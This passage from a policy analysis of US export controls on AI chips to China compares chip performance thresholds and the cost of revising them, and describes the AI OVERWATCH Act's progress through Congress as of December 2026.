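| H20 | No licence | Allowed | Depends on memory | Case by case |
| H200 | Presumption of denial | Depends on memory | Blocked | Case by case |
| B300 | Presumption of denial | Blocked | Blocked | Presumption of denial |
| Equal of the Ascend 950 | Presumption of denial | Allowed | Allowed | Case by case |

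All four limits block the B300, but they differ on every other chip. The 2023 limit gives the oddest result, since it blocks an American chip that is no better than one Huawei sells in large numbers.

Memory speed determines the result in two of the table's cells. The H20 has less than a third of the Ascend 950's computing power, but it reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second. That is within 10% of the 950DT and far above the 950PR, which reads at about 1,600, so whether the H20 passes would depend on which version officials chose. The H200 has 29% of the B300's computing power but 60% of its memory speed, so under a limit set at half the B300's level, it passes on computing power but fails on memory.

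The foundry rule's transistor limits, if BIS applied them to finished chips, would catch all four. At the density of SMIC's best process, one 400-square-millimetre die of an Ascend 950 would have

400 × 113 million ≈ 45 billion

transistors. In practice the presumption doesn't affect Nvidia, because BIS has put the company on its list of approved designers.

The limits diverge further over time. Nvidia's next chips, due in 2027, should have more than twice the B300's computing power, and the B300 would then qualify for sale to China under a rule of one half. Under the rolling threshold, it would not qualify until a comparable Chinese chip reached volume production, and Huawei doesn't plan such a chip before the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The choice between these two rules could therefore change the date the B300 qualifies by two years or more. The January 2026 limit would keep blocking the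 B300 until somebody changed it.

### Broad rules and exact limits

Every method so far sets a numerical limit, and chip designers can aim just below it. The H20 was 1.3% under one threshold. The alternative is to describe the use that the control targets and restrict anything that serves that use.

One bill before the U.S. Congress tries to keep the limits up to date by adding to its numerical limits any chip that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a restricted one. A seller would gain nothing by cutting a chip's performance by 2% to get under a limit. Officials could also restrict a new design without having predicted which feature would matter, which BIS failed to do when it guessed wrong about link speed in 2022 and overlooked memory speed in 2023.

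A broad rule hurts companies that sell harmless products. Raimondo said in 2023 that BIS's principle was not to be "more restrictive than necessary", and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned at the time that broad controls imposed by one country could send customers elsewhere. Broad definitions also lead to exceptions, and sellers can design products to qualify for them. The U.S. House version of the same bill excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 also excluded ordinary central processors.

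The foundry rule is a reasonable compromise. It treats advanced processors as restricted by default and uses exact, easily checked numbers to exempt harmless ones. An error in those numbers therefore usually delays a legal sale rather than letting a restricted capability through, as the error in the 2022 limit did.

### The price of frequent revision

Frequent revision is harder to recommend because changing the rules burdens both BIS and exporters. The two BIS rules of October 2023 ran to 295 and 141 pages. They were long partly because exporters had complained that the 2022 rule required checks that were "burdensome and possibly unimplementable" for many of them, so BIS listed nine product categories where controlled chips might turn up. One company that sold equipment for growing silicon crystals told BIS that its supply-chain team had no work because all its exports were on hold. It had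 been relying on special letters of permission that BIS stopped issuing.

Large firms can hire lawyers to follow changes to the rules, but a small supplier may stop selling anything to China, even goods that are still legal. A Chinese company that expects the rules to change every few months also has good reason to choose Huawei, even when Nvidia's chip is better and currently allowed.

Each revision that tightens a limit also risks a rush to buy. The one-month grace period before the HBM limit took effect allowed seven million stacks to be shipped to China. BIS could avoid most of this by making rules take effect the day it announces them, as it did with chipmaking machines in 2022. But immediate rules would also affect companies whose goods are already paid for or at sea, and leaks during months of talks with allies can still warn buyers well in advance.

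BIS also has limited resources for monitoring chips, writing rules and processing licences. Raimondo told a defence conference in December 2023 that the agency had a budget of $200 million, "like the cost of a few fighter jets" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). That money has to cover every controlled product and country, not only chips for China. A rolling threshold would add a yearly assessment, and case-by-case review adds work for every sale. The schedule in the foundry rule needs the least attention once it is in place, which is an advantage for a small agency.

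### Adding controls one at a time

Critics of the gradual approach argue that each new control shows China what to replace next. Washington restricted processors in 2022 and standalone HBM in 2024, and a Chinese planner could have guessed that the machines for making HBM would follow. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* notes that Beijing's drive to make its own chips became clearer after the 2022 rules.

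The criticism depends on when Chinese firms start work on replacements. Suppose that China needs three foreign products to make AI chips and takes five years to replace each. If Washington restricts all three in 2022, China replaces them by 2027. If Washington instead restricts one each in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and Chinese firms begin work on each product only when they lose it, they replace the last one in 2031. The gradual approach then leaves China without at least one of the products for nine years instead of five.

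But suppose Chinese firms take the first control as a warning and start work on all three in 2022. They finish in 2027 either way. The 2024 control is useful for three years and the 2026 control for one, and China has free use of both products until they are restricted. In that case, restricting everything at once would have been better.

Chinese firms do seem to prepare for controls in advance. YMTC began removing American equipment in 2019, before any significant control applied to it, and CXMT bought years' worth of machines because it expected BIS to blacklist it. But stockpiling foreign products is easier than replacing them. Chinese companies had months of warning about the HBM limit and still had no volume production of HBM3E two years after it. The criticism is therefore strongest for products that China can stockpile or nearly make, and weak for EUV machines.

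The US can't always choose the sweeping option. It needs allies' cooperation to restrict most chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and if it had waited for them to agree on everything, AI chips would have remained freely available to China well after 2022.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Most of these ideas had no legal force by early December 2026, and Congress was closest to adopting a fixed limit.

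| Method | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly review | A former secretary's promise, not binding |
| Letters about individual chips | An existing BIS power |
| Rolling threshold and 10% cap | A proposal in a letter, not adopted by BIS |
| Sliding scale | No formula in force |
| Transistor schedule | In force, with the next increase due in 2027 |
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | In the text of the defence bill, not yet law |

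The ban on selling China chips like Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 comes from the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. A Senate bill with sponsors from both parties followed on 30 April, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had got the act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

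Banks presents the act as support for President Trump's existing policy, but Lawfare reports that the White House's AI adviser criticised the bill, while national security experts praised it. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that chip controls had no place in the defence bill and would harm American industry. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the chip measures to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law.

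The text released on 8 December would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months, down from at least two years in the early House version. According to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to issue individual licences for weaker chips and certify to Congress that each export would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The January 2026 rule already has similar conditions. They come partly from Banks's earlier GAIN Act, which passed the Senate in 2025 and would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

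Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also require companies to track their chips and the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. BIS's November rule already covers large rentals, but a statute would make it harder for a later administration to drop the requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga's amendment (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would have had officials begin by studying ways to verify where chips are. Good tracking would also help with timing, because officials would find out sooner when chips are diverted.

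Statutory limits are hard to revise. The April Senate bill sets its ban at a TPP of 21,000, the same as the January rule. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, reports that the Commerce Department could not change the bill's thresholds until 24 months after it had completed a national AI strategy. That limit is 39% of the B300's computing power. If American chips keep doubling in power every 17 months, the limit will equal 15% of the best chip's computing power after two years. Huawei's planned Ascend 970 would be well above the limit, and officials might have no power to raise the limit before 2029.

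According to PolicyRisk, the Senate bill also sets a lower limit for some new products, banning certain chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP as low as 4,800. This would discourage Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the main limit. It could also make the rules inconsistent, since BIS could license the H200 for China while the law banned a new American chip with half the H200's computing power, equal to the Ascend 950 that Huawei already sells there.
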